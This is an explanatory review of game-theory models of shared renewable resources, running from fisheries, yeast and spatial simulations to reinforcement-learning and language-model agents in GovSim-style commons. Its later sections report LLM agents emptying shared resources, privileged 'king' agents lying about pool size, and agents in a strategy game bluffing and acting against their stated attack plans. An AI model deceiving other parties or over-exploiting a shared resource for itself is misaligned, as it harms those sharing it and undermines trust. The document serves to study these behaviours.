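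Tilman and colleagues proved that this basic fishery never cycles indefinitely. If the stock is profitable when everyone fishes lightly and unprofitable when everyone fishes hard, the fleet settles into a stable mix of light and hard fishing. Extra effort then earns nothing, as in Gordon's open-access fishery.

The fishery settles down because a boat's profit depends only on the stock and its own effort. With the stock fixed, a boat gains the same from fishing hard whether no other boat does so or all of them do. The incentives to lead and to follow are therefore equal, which is the fixed-state test in another form. A lasting cycle requires the product of the incentives to follow to be larger than the product of the incentives to lead, and here the two products are equal. Any purely environmentally mediated dilemma with this kind of payoff and regrowth will also settle down.

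Cycles occur only if something favours followers in particular. They appeared when Tilman and colleagues assumed that a fishing method becomes more efficient as more crews use it and learn from one another. A price that falls as the total catch rises did not produce cycles, because it affects all boats alike. In the model of Weitz and colleagues, direct contact plays this role, since each agent's payoff depends on its partner's choice as well as on the environment.

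### Two states and one temptation

Replicator dynamics usually describes agents that either always cooperate or always defect. Agents that remember the last round can respond to it, and a change in the environment can then be part of the punishment for defecting. In *Evolution of cooperation in stochastic games*, Hilbe, Šimsa and colleagues showed in 2018 that cooperation can evolve in a game whose state depends on the players' choices, even if cooperation would fail in each state alone.

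*The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* (Kleshnina, Hilbe and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which two players meet repeatedly. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 1.8 in a rich environment or 1.3 in a poor one. The environment becomes poor if either player defects. Suppose both players follow a rule called *win-stay, lose-shift*, under which they cooperate after any round in which they made the same choice and defect otherwise. If one player breaks the rule by defecting once, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation.

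Whether the defection pays depends on how the environment recovers. With *automatic recovery*, it is poor for one round and then rich again whatever the players do. With *earned recovery*, it stays poor until at least one of them cooperates. The table gives the payoffs of the player who considers defecting:

| | Never defects | Defects, environment always rich | Defects, automatic recovery | Defects, earned recovery |
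|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Round 1** | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| **Round 2** | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Round 3** | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| **Total** | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.1 |

Defecting gains 0.2 in an environment that is always rich and 0.7 (1.6 rather than 0.9) in one that is always poor. But with earned recovery, defecting loses 0.3, because the pair must cooperate for a round in the poor environment before the rich one returns. Automatic recovery removes this penalty, because the poor round coincides with the round in which both players defect and earn nothing anyway.

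### When it helps to know the state

Players who can see the state can fix the weakness of automatic recovery. After a defection, both defect through the poor round and the rich round that follows, then cooperate once the environment is poor again. The defector then gets 1.8 + 0 + 0 + 0.3 = 2.1 over four rounds instead of 3.2. Players who can't see the state and remember only the last round's choices can't do this, because they can't tell whether mutual defection happened in the poor state or the rich one.

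Kleshnina and colleagues simulated populations of 100 players who made occasional mistakes and tended to copy strategies that earned more. With automatic recovery, players learned to cooperate if they could see the state and mostly defected if they could not. With earned recovery, informed and uninformed populations both cooperated a great deal, but the uninformed ones cooperated slightly more. Win-stay, lose-shift already works in that case without information about the state. Players who see the state can drift towards variants of this strategy that do equally well for a time but are easier for defectors to exploit.

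Not knowing the state of the environment also helped in a game where a poor environment recovers slowly, with a 20% chance after each round of mutual cooperation. Informed players often adopted a rule that withholds cooperation while the environment is poor, even if both players have just cooperated. This delays the recovery and gives defectors an opportunity. When recovery was more likely, information tended to help.

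Knowing the state of the environment had no effect on cooperation in 21 of the 64 two-state games where chance plays no part in the transitions, and increased it in most of the rest. Ignorance had a sizeable advantage in only two games. Kleshnina and colleagues found no simple way to predict which games would show this advantage, and they compared only perfect information with none.

### An environment for each pair

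*Evolutionary dynamics with game transitions* (Su, McAvoy and colleagues, 2019) reports a related result without memory or retaliation. Each agent either always cooperates or always defects, and interacts with k neighbours on a network. When an agent dies, its neighbours compete to fill the gap. If the game never changes and payoffs have only a slight effect on reproduction, cooperation has the advantage only when the benefit of a cooperative act is more than k times its cost, so more than 100 times if each agent has 100 neighbours.

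Su and colleagues then let the game between two neighbours change. If both cooperate, their next acts of cooperation are worth b₁. If either defects, they are worth a smaller amount, b₂. With cost c, the condition becomes

b₁/c > k − ((k − 1)/2) × (b₁ − b₂)/c.

For k = 100, c = 1 and a difference of 1 between b₁ and b₂, the requirement falls from 100 to 50.5. This small difference has a large effect because its size matters relative to the cost of cooperating, not the benefit. It works as if two cooperators each received a bonus of about 0.98, which nearly offsets the cost of 1. If mutual cooperation instead leads to the poorer game and one-sided defection to the richer one, the requirement rises to about 150.

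But each pair of agents in this model has its own environment. A defector degrades only the environments it shares with its partners, so it suffers the consequences itself, whereas a factory that pollutes a shared lake harms everyone who uses it. Su and colleagues point out that the effect disappears in earlier models where everyone faces the same environment at any moment. In those models, agents that always defect still take over if defection has the higher payoff in every state.

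### Memory and poor eyesight

*Adaptive dynamics of eco-evolutionary repeated games* (Mandal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) makes agents that share an environment more realistic by letting them react to their partners. An agent cooperates with probability p if its partner has just cooperated and with probability q if its partner has just defected. Both probabilities evolve in small steps. When cooperators and defectors affect the resource equally strongly, the resource grows if p + q is above 1.

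This favours agents that forgive. If agents cooperate with probability 0.95 after a partner cooperates but only 0.01 after a partner defects, one lapse sets off a long run of retaliation. They then cooperate only 17% of the time, and the resource shrinks. If the second probability is 0.3, they cooperate 86% of the time and the resource grows. Mandal and colleagues found that, from some starting strategies, the resource recovers completely even if defection gives a higher payoff in a single encounter, whether the environment is rich or poor. From others it still collapses, and for some payoffs the strategies and the resource settle into a stable cycle. In the model of Weitz and colleagues, where strategies are fixed, complete recovery never lasts.

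Patra, Das Bairagya and Chakraborty (2025), in *Bayesian eco-evolutionary game dynamics*, studied agents that can't see the resource clearly. Each takes a noisy reading of its level and judges it "rich" if the reading is above a cut-off. Patra and colleagues chose payoffs that favour heavy use when an agent believes the resource is rich and light use when it believes the resource is depleted, so a population that behaves this way evolves. What happens to the resource then depends on the noise. With a cut-off of 0.5, the extreme cases are:

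| | Accurate readings | Readings that are pure noise |
|---|---|---|
| **Light users restore twice as fast as heavy users degrade** | settles at 0.5 | recovers fully |
| **Light users restore half as fast as heavy users degrade** | settles at 0.5 | collapses |

When agents' readings are accurate, the resource stays at the cut-off, because everyone uses less as soon as it falls below that level and more as soon as it rises above it. When the readings are pure noise, half of the agents use the resource heavily at any moment, whatever its condition. The outcome depends entirely on whether the other half can make up for the damage, so noise can save a resource that restores itself easily but destroy one that doesn't.

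Patra and colleagues found no cycles, probably because their agents change their behaviour as soon as their reading changes. In the earlier models, a population's behaviour changes only as one type of agent replaces another, and this delay lets the environment overshoot.

### Feedback in yeast

The best-known experiment on this kind of feedback uses baker's yeast, which can live on table sugar if it makes invertase, an enzyme that splits the sugar into simpler ones. According to *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies*, a commentary on this research, the cell that makes the enzyme captures only about 1% of the simple sugar, and the rest drifts away to its neighbours. Cheater strains that make no invertase avoid the burden of making it and live on the simple sugar that other cells release.

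That 1% creates the condition that Weitz and colleagues found necessary to prevent ruin. In a sparse culture, little simple sugar is available, so a cell that makes its own has an advantage even if its neighbours make none. In a dense culture full of cooperators, every cell has plenty of sugar and cheaters grow faster.

Sanchez and Gore (2013), in *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics*, tracked the density of the yeast and the share of cooperators in hundreds of cultures over 50 to 100 generations. Large populations with enough cooperators spiralled towards a stable mixture of cooperators and cheaters. Small populations died out even as the incentives turned in favour of cooperation and the share of cooperators rose, because the cells could not produce enough sugar in time.

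Cheaters barely changed the density at which the mixed populations settled, but they made these populations less able to survive when conditions suddenly worsened, a danger that measuring density alone would not have revealed.

The spirals confirm that the feedback runs in both directions, and they resemble the dying cycle rather than the permanent or growing one. Moreno-Fenoll, Cavaliere and colleagues (2017), in *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks can rescue cooperation in microbial populations*, observed another part of the predicted loop, in which cooperation returns after a collapse. They engineered bacteria that need a shared compound to survive a lethal stress. Cheaters caused the population to collapse, but the collapse helped cooperators persist, provided that the environment was spatially divided and the compound was essential to the bacteria.

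Evidence for lasting cycles is much weaker. Tilman and colleagues suggest looking for them in meadows. Legumes such as clover do well in nitrogen-poor soil because bacteria in their roots capture nitrogen from the air. Some of it leaks into the soil, where grasses can use it without helping to capture it. As grasses take over, the nitrogen runs down again. They expect all four incentives to be positive and the incentives to follow to be the stronger ones, since an established species usually spreads more easily than a new one establishes itself. If the nitrogen leaks slowly enough, legumes and grasses should alternate. They based this prediction on reasoning about how the plants compete and did not measure the incentives or the speed of the leak.

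## Where the damage falls: distance, movement and exclusion

Grasses in a meadow can exploit clover only because some of the nitrogen it fixes leaks away from its roots. If all of it stayed there, the clover would get the whole benefit. Likewise, an agent would bear all the harm it causes if that harm stayed around it. Who bears the effects of an act therefore depends on how fast those effects spread and how fast the agents move.

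### How spreading divides a cost

Suppose each square of a large grid holds one factory and a pond. Dumping a unit of waste saves a factory 3 units but does 10 units of damage in total. The waste spreads in steps before it does any damage. In each step, half of the waste on each square stays and an eighth moves to each of the four neighbouring squares.

| Steps of spreading | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Even spread over 100 squares |
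|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Share that falls on the polluter** | 100% | 50% | 31% | 22% | 1% |
| **Cost to the polluter** | 10 | 5 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| **Does dumping pay?** | no | no | no | yes | yes |

The total damage is the same in every column. With little spreading, a factory is better off not dumping. After three steps, it is better off dumping, and the factories face a social dilemma.

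The polluter's share after two steps is 31% rather than 25%, because some of the waste comes back. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* uses the same kind of random walk to model how useful chemicals spread among cells, and these chemicals can also return to the cell that made them. A producer's share of a benefit is calculated in the same way as its share of a cost. If a factory could pay 3 to create 10 units of benefit, it would do so out of self-interest as long as the benefit spread no more than two steps.

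The condition for production is stricter under evolution, because a cell competes with the neighbours it helps. For cells in a line, *Diffusive Public Goods and Coexistence of Cooperators and Cheaters* shows that for a single producer's descendants to take over, the benefit the producer keeps, minus the benefit that reaches the nearest non-producer, must exceed the cost of production. Suppose a cell makes something worth 10, keeps half and loses a quarter to each neighbour. Production then spreads only if it costs less than 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, whereas an agent indifferent to its neighbours would produce at any cost below 5. *Spatial dilemmas of diffusible public goods* (Allen, Gore and Nowak, 2013) studied colonies of other shapes and also found that cooperation depends partly on how much the producer retains.

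### When neighbours spoil each other's surroundings

In *Environmental feedback drives cooperation in spatial social dilemmas*, Szolnoki and Chen (2018) simulated agents that play a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours and tend to copy those who earn more. Meeting a cooperator is worth more in a cooperative neighbourhood. On a grid, this payoff is multiplied by 1 + αn/5, where n is the number of cooperators among the agent and its four neighbours, and α is the strength of the feedback.

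To see the effect, suppose that a cooperator earns 1 from another cooperator and a defector earns 1.1, before the multiplication, and that nobody earns anything from a defector. If everyone else cooperates, the totals are:

| | No feedback (α = 0) | Strong feedback (α = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| **A lone defector** | 4.4 | 39.6 |
| **A cooperator next to it** | 3 | 27 |
| **Each of two adjoining defectors** | 3.3 | 23.1 |
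| **A cooperator next to one of them** | 3 | 27 |

A lone defector earns more than the cooperators around it, so a neighbour copies it. Without feedback, the two defectors still earn more than their neighbours, and defection can keep spreading. If feedback is strong, they spoil each other's surroundings and earn less than their neighbours, so one of them soon switches back. In the simulations, cooperators took over at levels of temptation that would otherwise have eliminated them, although lone defectors survived for a long time. The same feedback made no difference in a population where everyone mixes, because defectors and cooperators then face the same conditions.

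The environment in that model is only the current number of cooperators. *Coevolutionary game dynamics with localized environmental resource feedback* instead gives every square a lasting resource. As in the factory grid, half the effect of each act falls on the agent's own square and an eighth on each neighbour. The agents consider only their immediate payoff, so future damage to their own square does not deter them.

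When cooperators restore the resource twice as fast as defectors consume it and the resource changes slowly, the whole grid swings between rich and depleted. If the resource changes about three times as fast, the swings die away and clusters form. Defection spreads into rich areas and depletes them, while cooperation spreads into poor areas and restores them. Individual places keep changing, but at different times, so the average stays steady. About a third of the agents cooperate on average whether or not the whole grid swings, so local feedback prevents the general collapses here without making the population more cooperative.

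### Leaving a poor place

In these models the agents stay where they are. Suppose instead that they can move, and that waste remains on one square and does 1 unit of damage per round for ten rounds. An agent that stays there bears all 10 units, while one that moves to a clean square after two rounds bears only 2 and leaves the other 8 to whoever comes next. If dumping saves an agent 3 units, only the agent that moves gains from it.

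Movement can nevertheless favour restraint. Pepper and Smuts (2000) showed this with a simulation of foraging in *A mechanism for the Evolution of Altruism Among Non-kin*. Their mechanism requires only that the cooperative trait affect the quality of the local environment and that organisms be more likely to leave poor places than good ones. Places stripped by greedy foragers then empty out, while places with restrained foragers keep their occupants. Restrained foragers therefore end up together without being related or recognising one another.

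Le Page and Bommel (2011) rebuilt the simulation in *Replication of ECEC model*. A forager uses 2 units of energy per period, and a full-grown plant holds 10. Restrained foragers eat half of a plant, and unrestrained ones eat 99%. Plants regrow logistically, with a growth rate of 0.2. A full-grown plant that has lost half its energy can feed a restrained forager again in the next period, but one that has lost 99% needs 18 periods before it can feed even an unrestrained forager for one period.

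Foragers move to the best free spot nearby, or to a random one if no plant within reach would feed them. The outcome depends on where the plants are:

- **Plants everywhere.** Unrestrained foragers eliminate restrained ones. They can strip a plant and step to the next, so they escape much of the damage they do.
- **Clusters of nine plants with six empty squares between them.** Restrained foragers survive and unrestrained ones disappear. A forager that leaves a ruined cluster has to cross bare ground, using energy at every step.

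So the same rule of movement can protect restraint or destroy it, depending on how hard it is to reach the next good place. *Environmental stochasticity, resource heterogeneity, and the evolution of cooperation* reports a similar effect in a model with uncertain rainfall. Agents that do not cooperate use up their local resources quickly, and many die on the way to distant patches. Fishing fleets with cheap fuel and many untouched grounds are more like the foragers with plants everywhere.

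In a later working paper, Pepper found that this kind of sorting can make unrelated neighbours as similar as close relatives. But the sorting favours whichever social trait is already common, and it can help spiteful traits evolve. It may therefore do more to protect an established group of restrained users than to help the first few.

Agents may also evolve to move more or less. In *Emergence of social inequality in the spatial harvesting of renewable public goods*, Joshi, Brännström and Dieckmann (2020) let harvesting and movement evolve together and found that consumers became sedentary when they harvested inefficiently. This may be because an agent that depletes a place slowly gains little by leaving it.

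### When the careful users move

Moving towards better places can harm a population even when light harvesters are better at it than heavy harvesters. *Spatial Pattern Formation in Eco-Evolutionary Games with Environment-Driven Motion* (Yao and Cooney, 2025) extends the model of Tilman and colleagues to a line of places. Both types of harvester drift towards higher environmental quality, and quality spreads to neighbouring places. Without movement, the two types are equally common, quality is 0.5 everywhere and the average payoff is 0.4.

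In the main example, clusters form once light harvesters respond to differences in quality more than about three times as strongly as heavy harvesters do. Just above that threshold, the light harvesters create pockets where quality and payoffs are higher than before, but quality falls elsewhere and the average payoff drops. When light harvesters respond five times as strongly, quality and payoffs are lower at every point on the line than they would be if nobody moved.

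Crowding probably explains much of this. In the model, death rates rise with local population density, so light harvesters that gather in good places die faster, and heavy harvesters take over the places they leave. As light harvesters respond more strongly to quality, their total number falls and the number of heavy harvesters rises. The model has only one dimension, and its payoffs also depend directly on what other harvesters do, so a real fishery or pasture might behave differently. Still, the result suggests that a policy's success in the best places may be a poor guide to its overall effect.

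### Apples that need other apples

Commons Harvest, one of the worlds in which Willis and colleagues measured self-interest, is a game in which agents can ruin one place while another stays healthy. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, set out its rules. An agent earns 1 point per apple, and an apple grows back at a rate that depends on how many others are still hanging within two squares:

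| Apples within two squares | 0 | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chance of regrowth per step** | 0 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| **Average wait if nothing else changes** | for ever | 100 steps | 20 steps | 10 steps |

Picking the last apple in an isolated patch therefore leaves it empty until the game resets after 1,000 steps. Agents can also fire a beam that removes any agent it hits from the game for 25 steps. A hit does not directly change any agent's score.

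A single agent with a small map to itself learned to harvest almost perfectly, so these agents were capable of learning restraint. Perolat and colleagues then trained twelve selfish agents together. An individual's score says little about a group, so they used four measures:

- *Efficiency* is the total number of apples collected per step.
- *Equality* is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. It is 1 if all agents collect the same amount, and 1/12 if one of twelve agents collects everything.
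- *Sustainability* is the average time at which agents collect apples. A steady harvest over 1,000 steps gives 500, and a steady harvest that ends halfway gives 250.
- *Peace* is the average number of agents that are not sitting out a hit.

For the first 900 games or so, the agents moved clumsily and apples stayed plentiful. As they got better at finding apples, they began to strip the map, and at the worst point no apples were left after about 500 steps. Each agent's better harvesting had made all of them worse off, and they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random.

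After about 1,500 games, the harvest began to recover, and it eventually rose slightly above its original level. The agents had learned to shoot each other when apples were scarce, and later when apples were more plentiful too, but they had not learned to leave apples for one another. With more agents sitting out, the apples had time to regrow. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents often exhausted the apples before the game ended.

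The fighting was itself a social dilemma. Late in training, agents that used the beam earned more than agents that did not, no matter how many others used it. But the group did best when seven agents did not use it.

### Guards and walls

Perolat and colleagues next gave the beam to only one of the twelve agents. It learned to drive the others out of a small territory, which let it harvest the apples there sustainably and collect more than they did. The other eleven shared most of the map and depleted it. The experiment does not show that exclusion helped the group, since the unarmed agents had nowhere else to go.

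In a further experiment, every agent had the beam and the researchers added walls. When each region had a single entrance, the first agent to learn to guard one could take most of the rewards for a long time, and equality fell. That agent's advantage eventually faded if the regions were equally productive, but lasted if one was richer than the others. With extra entrances or no walls, learning first gave no advantage of this kind.

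Guarding can require cooperation too. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of test worlds for learning agents, includes a version of Commons Harvest in which defending a room takes two players. Each has to trust the other to guard a door and not to overharvest. Some test scenarios add visitors that never fire but harvest unsustainably, so the residents may need to keep out even peaceful outsiders.

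### Paying agents to keep their surroundings rich

A designer can change what agents are rewarded for instead of excluding them. Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026), in *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, inferred a reward function from example games. They recorded 500 games of a simplified Commons Harvest with two agents and one tree of 16 apples. The agents moved at random, and some apples disappeared halfway through each game. The researchers ranked the games by how well the group withstood this loss, based on how much the agents ate, how many apples remained, how equal the shares were and how long agents waited between apples. They then used a program to search for a reward function that would give higher-ranked games higher total rewards.

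The best version added this learned reward to the usual point for eating an apple. The learned reward put large weights on being close to apples and having many of them nearby. An agent that strips the apples around it therefore loses reward immediately, so it bears part of the harm it causes.

In tests with new disruptions, the agents ate the last apple in 13.2% of games, far less often than agents with ordinary rewards, and they also ate more in total. One agent roamed widely while the other stayed near the right-hand edge, so they partly divided the space without walls or a beam. A larger map had four agents and three trees, each of which died for good once agents had stripped it:

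| | Learned reward added | Reward for eating only | Random movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Games in which agents ate the last apple** | 6 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| **Average apples eaten** | 22.9 | 16.7 | 14.5 |
| **Average length in steps (limit 2,000)** | 1,923 | 1,450 | 760 |

The method depends heavily on the designers, who chose the features that the reward could use. Versions without hand-picked features did worse. The agents could also see the whole map. More importantly, one designer set every agent's rewards, which is rarely possible when the users of a resource answer to different people.

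### Would private plots solve the dilemma?

The case for dividing a commons into private plots is that each owner bears all the damage from overuse and so has a reason to avoid it. The lone agent in Commons Harvest and the armed agent in its territory are both evidence for this. A very impatient owner may still exhaust a plot, as in the logistic fishery.

Fencing suits resources that stay in place, such as trees and grass, but it does not contain groundwater or smoke. People have also divided up some fisheries. Perolat and colleagues cite research on territories among lobster fishers in Maine and Northumberland, and a laboratory experiment by Janssen and Ostrom in which players of a similar harvesting game often divided the space among themselves.

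Fish can also leave a plot. Suppose that a coast is divided into plots, each like the fishery with K = 100, r = 0.4 and b = 0.9. After the fish breed, a share m of those in each plot swims to other plots, and fish from elsewhere swim in. An owner who leaves one more fish in the water keeps only part of what it produces, so the sole owner's rule for when to stop fishing becomes

b(1 − m)(1 + r(1 − 2S/K)) = 1.

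| Share of fish that leave each year | 0 | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fish each owner leaves in the water** | 36 | 29 | 21 | 12 | 1 | 0 |

If one owner held all the plots, it would leave 36 fish in each, because a fish that left one plot would arrive in another. With separate owners, the dilemma returns as soon as fish cross the boundaries. Once a little over a fifth of the fish leave each plot every year, every owner does best by catching all the fish in their plot. Larger plots would help if a smaller share of the fish then reached a boundary. Otherwise, neighbouring owners need to agree on how many fish to leave, much as the users of an undivided commons do. *Emergence of cooperative behaviours in the management of mobile ecological resources* therefore measures cooperation by how much a manager's action benefits immediate neighbours.

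Dividing a shared resource into plots also requires some way to decide who gets them. In the walled maps, the first agent to learn how to guard an entrance took the most, although it had no better claim than the others. Assigning plots in advance could avoid that competition, but plots of equal area can still produce different amounts. Where rain is patchy and unpredictable, a herder confined to one plot can lose everything in a dry year, whereas access to a larger shared pasture would let the herder move the animals to wherever the grass has grown.

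## Language-model agents sharing a renewable resource

The learning agents in Commons Harvest had to discover by trial and error that apples run out. A language-model agent can read the rules before it starts, work out what will happen if everyone takes too much, and suggest a limit to the others. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation built to test whether such agents would preserve a shared resource. Many later experiments use GovSim or borrow its rules.

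### The GovSim fishery

In GovSim's main story, five agents fish a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month has three steps:

1. All agents choose their catches privately and fish at the same time.
2. Everyone sees what each agent caught, and the agents talk freely.
3. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons.

The lake dies for good if the stock falls below 5 tons, and a run lasts at most 12 months. If each agent takes 10 tons, 50 remain and double to 100, so the fishery lasts for ever. If each takes 15, only 25 remain, and these double to 50. The agents want 75 tons in the second month, so they empty the lake. Even one extra ton each is fatal if they never adjust:

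| Monthly catch per agent | 10 | 11 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Month in which the lake is empty** | never | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| **Total catch in 12 months** | 600 | 195 | 125 | 100 |

Suppose four agents take 10 tons each and the fifth takes 11. The 49 tons left grow to 98, so the group must catch 2 tons less next month for the stock to return to 100. If all five share that cut equally, the fifth agent has gained 1 ton and lost 0.4, while the other four have lost 1.6 between them.

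An agent that empties the lake gets the 60 tons the others leave, but only once, whereas restraint brings it 10 tons a month, or 120 in a year. Emptying the lake yields more only when fewer than six months remain. A selfish agent that plans ahead therefore has a reason to overfish a little, but no reason to destroy the lake early.

Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models on the fishery and on two other scenarios with the same arithmetic, a pasture and a polluted river. Most of the agents still destroyed the resource. OpenAI's GPT-4o did best, preserving the resource for the full year in 53.3% of runs, followed by Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus at 46.7% and GPT-4-turbo at 40%. Four models, including Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-3-70B, took all 100 units in the first month of every run. All of these models are now several generations old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

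### Talk and one added sentence

Piatti and colleagues next took the four models that had survived in more than a tenth of their runs and stopped the agents from talking. Overuse rose by 22%. When these agents could talk, they mostly agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable one. They hardly ever threatened or scolded one another, unlike people in laboratory commons.

Such agreements were fragile. In another test, four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle on a limit before a fifth agent arrived with instructions to maximise its own profit. The survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%. In one of the better runs, the newcomer took a large catch at first, then cut back after the others objected.

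The researchers also tried *universalisation*, the moral test of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. They added to each agent's memory a statement that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than a specified amount. Groups then survived four months longer on average.

This sentence asks agents to think about everyone's behaviour and also gives them the sustainable limit, which they would otherwise have to calculate. van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, compared different kinds of hints and found that older models gained a lot from explicit limits, while newer ones coped better when the limit was only implied. For the older models, much of the sentence's benefit may have come from the number it gave them.

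In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025), groups of agents running GPT-4o-mini, a small model, emptied the lake in the first month, with each agent taking 20 tons. With the added sentence, they took the sustainable catch all year.

The agents talk only after the first harvest, so discussion can't help a group that empties the lake in that harvest. Curvo and colleagues put GPT-4o-mini into groups with the stronger DeepSeek-V3, which had managed the lake almost perfectly in groups of its own. A single GPT-4o-mini agent among four DeepSeek-V3 agents overfished at first, then cut its catch when the others raised the overfishing, and all of these groups lasted the year. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, one run in three lasted the year. With three or four, the fish stock usually collapsed in the first month.

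### One agent with more power

GovSim gives every agent the same rights, but *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) gives one agent in a group of four an advantage. The agents share a pool of $120 and can't talk to each other. After each of 12 rounds, the money left in the pool doubles, up to $120, but the pool collapses if less than $12 remains. Each round, an agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what the group leaves in the pool.

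In the equal version, all four choose at once and can take up to $30 each. A "boss" has the same limit but chooses last, after seeing what the others took. A "king" chooses last and can take everything that is left. In the final version, the king also announces the size of the pool to the others beforehand and can lie about it. The table gives the share of five runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds:

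| | Equal power | Boss | King | King who announces the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| **GPT-5** | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| **o3** | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| **Llama-3.3-70B** | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **o4-mini** | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Five more models, including some from 2026, showed a similar overall decline. Across all eleven, survival fell by 34.5% with a boss, 72.7% with a king and 87.3% with a king who announced the pool.

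Even a selfish king should usually preserve the pool. Suppose the three others take $15 each, leaving $75. If the king also takes $15, it earns 5 + 15 = 20 and the pool refills, so it can earn 20 every round, or 240 in total. If it takes all $75, it earns 25 and the game ends. In the runs that GPT-4o and o3 completed, the king took little until the last round, when there were no later rounds to preserve the pool for.

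Borah modelled the game on a laboratory experiment by Cox, Ostrom and Walker. Kings run by the smaller models took three to four times as much as the human kings had. The difference is especially surprising because the people played only once, so they had no later rounds to save the pool for.

### Larger groups

Willis and colleagues asked three small models to write strategies for a collective-risk game, a public goods game and a renewable common-pool game. In the common-pool game, a careful player takes half of an equal share of the stock each round, and a greedy player takes a full share. A full stock recovers completely if everyone is careful and disappears in one round if everyone is greedy.

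Players have a much stronger incentive to act selfishly in larger groups. A player who is greedy once, when the stock is full and everyone else is careful, gains one extra normal catch. The stock then takes several rounds to recover, which reduces the greedy player's later catches by a total of about 0.35 of a normal catch in a group of 4, but less than 0.02 in a group of 64. In the public goods game, contributions are doubled and split equally among all players, so a player who contributes 1 point gets back 0.5 points in a group of 4 and 0.03 in a group of 64.

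The researchers again simulated 512 users who tended to imitate successful ones, and measured payoffs on the same scale from 0% to 100%:

| | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| **Common pool: users who tell agents to serve the group** | 56% | 19% |
| **Common pool: payoff** | 91% | 15% |
| **Public goods: users who tell agents to serve the group** | 40% | 11% |
| **Public goods: payoff** | 65% | 4% |

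Small groups help because some consist entirely of cooperators, who then earn enough that others copy them. This almost never happens by chance in groups of 64.

Instructing a model to serve the group did not always lead to high payoffs either. When Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite wrote every strategy for a group of 64 under this instruction, the players reached only half of the best possible payoff in the common-pool game. Strategies written by Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4 Mini under the same instruction did well at every group size.

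### Silence, stated friendships and lies

Agents often have to share a system without being able to talk to each other. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, argue that this poses a particular problem for copies of one model. Suppose two such agents must pick up different balls from a table. If they reason alike, they reach for the same ball, both fail, and both switch to the same second choice. Asking each agent to predict the other may not help, since each would be predicting its own reasoning.

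Yuan and colleagues instead told agents to decide whether a task required them to work together, divide it or take turns, and then to do the part that matched their role. In GovSim, when agents could not talk to one another, those given these instructions had a total catch of 400, compared with 207 for agents that tried to predict one another.

But identical reasoning can be useful in a fishery. If every agent concludes that 10 tons is the right catch, the lake is safe. The method also includes an instruction to divide anything that one agent's use takes from the rest, which is close to an instruction to work out a fair share. Its success in GovSim may therefore come more from this hint than from solving the problem of identical agents.

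Agents' beliefs about their relationships also matter. Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, tested four models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B. Without changing the rules, they added statements to GovSim prompts about how favourably agents regarded one another, how much they trusted one another or how they responded to one another's proposals.

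In groups of three, wholly positive relations gave clearly better results than wholly negative ones in 10 of 12 comparisons. But compared with prompts that didn't mention relations, positive statements improved results in some cases and worsened them in others. GPT-4.1's results hardly changed in groups of five.

Communication also lets agents mislead one another. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) studied a game in which agents build industry and armies, attack their neighbours and draw on a shared biosphere. If the biosphere runs out, everyone loses. Agents can announce whom they plan to attack next, and some acted against their announcements even without permission to lie. Giving them permission mainly led to more bluffs and diversions, with little increase in direct betrayal.

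The researchers misled the agents too, by telling them that green energy restores the biosphere when it only slows the loss. Agents depleted the biosphere more slowly, and lied less, when they could see how much of it was left. Announcing attacks reduced the risk of extinction even though some of the announcements were false. Because attacks harm other agents directly, the game mixes an environmental dilemma with an ordinary conflict. Its results may not apply to agents that can affect one another only through a shared resource.

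### Agents that write their own laws

Ostrom found that people who preserve a commons usually have a say in its rules. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) gives language-model agents a similar power in a version of GovSim. After each harvest, agents can propose a law written as a short computer program. A checker runs the program on a copy of the fishery and shows the agents a summary of its effects. The law takes effect if a majority votes for it. Laws can limit catches, impose penalties, move savings between agents or exile a member.

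Each of the five agents needs 7 tons a round, or 35 in all. An agent that catches less must use its savings, and it starves when these run out. Rehm tested eight models, mostly small or medium-sized, with five runs each in three fisheries. The table shows how many runs lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving:

| Fishery | Sustainable catch per round | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|---|
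| **Plentiful** | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| **Tight** | falls to 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| **Scarce** | falls to 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

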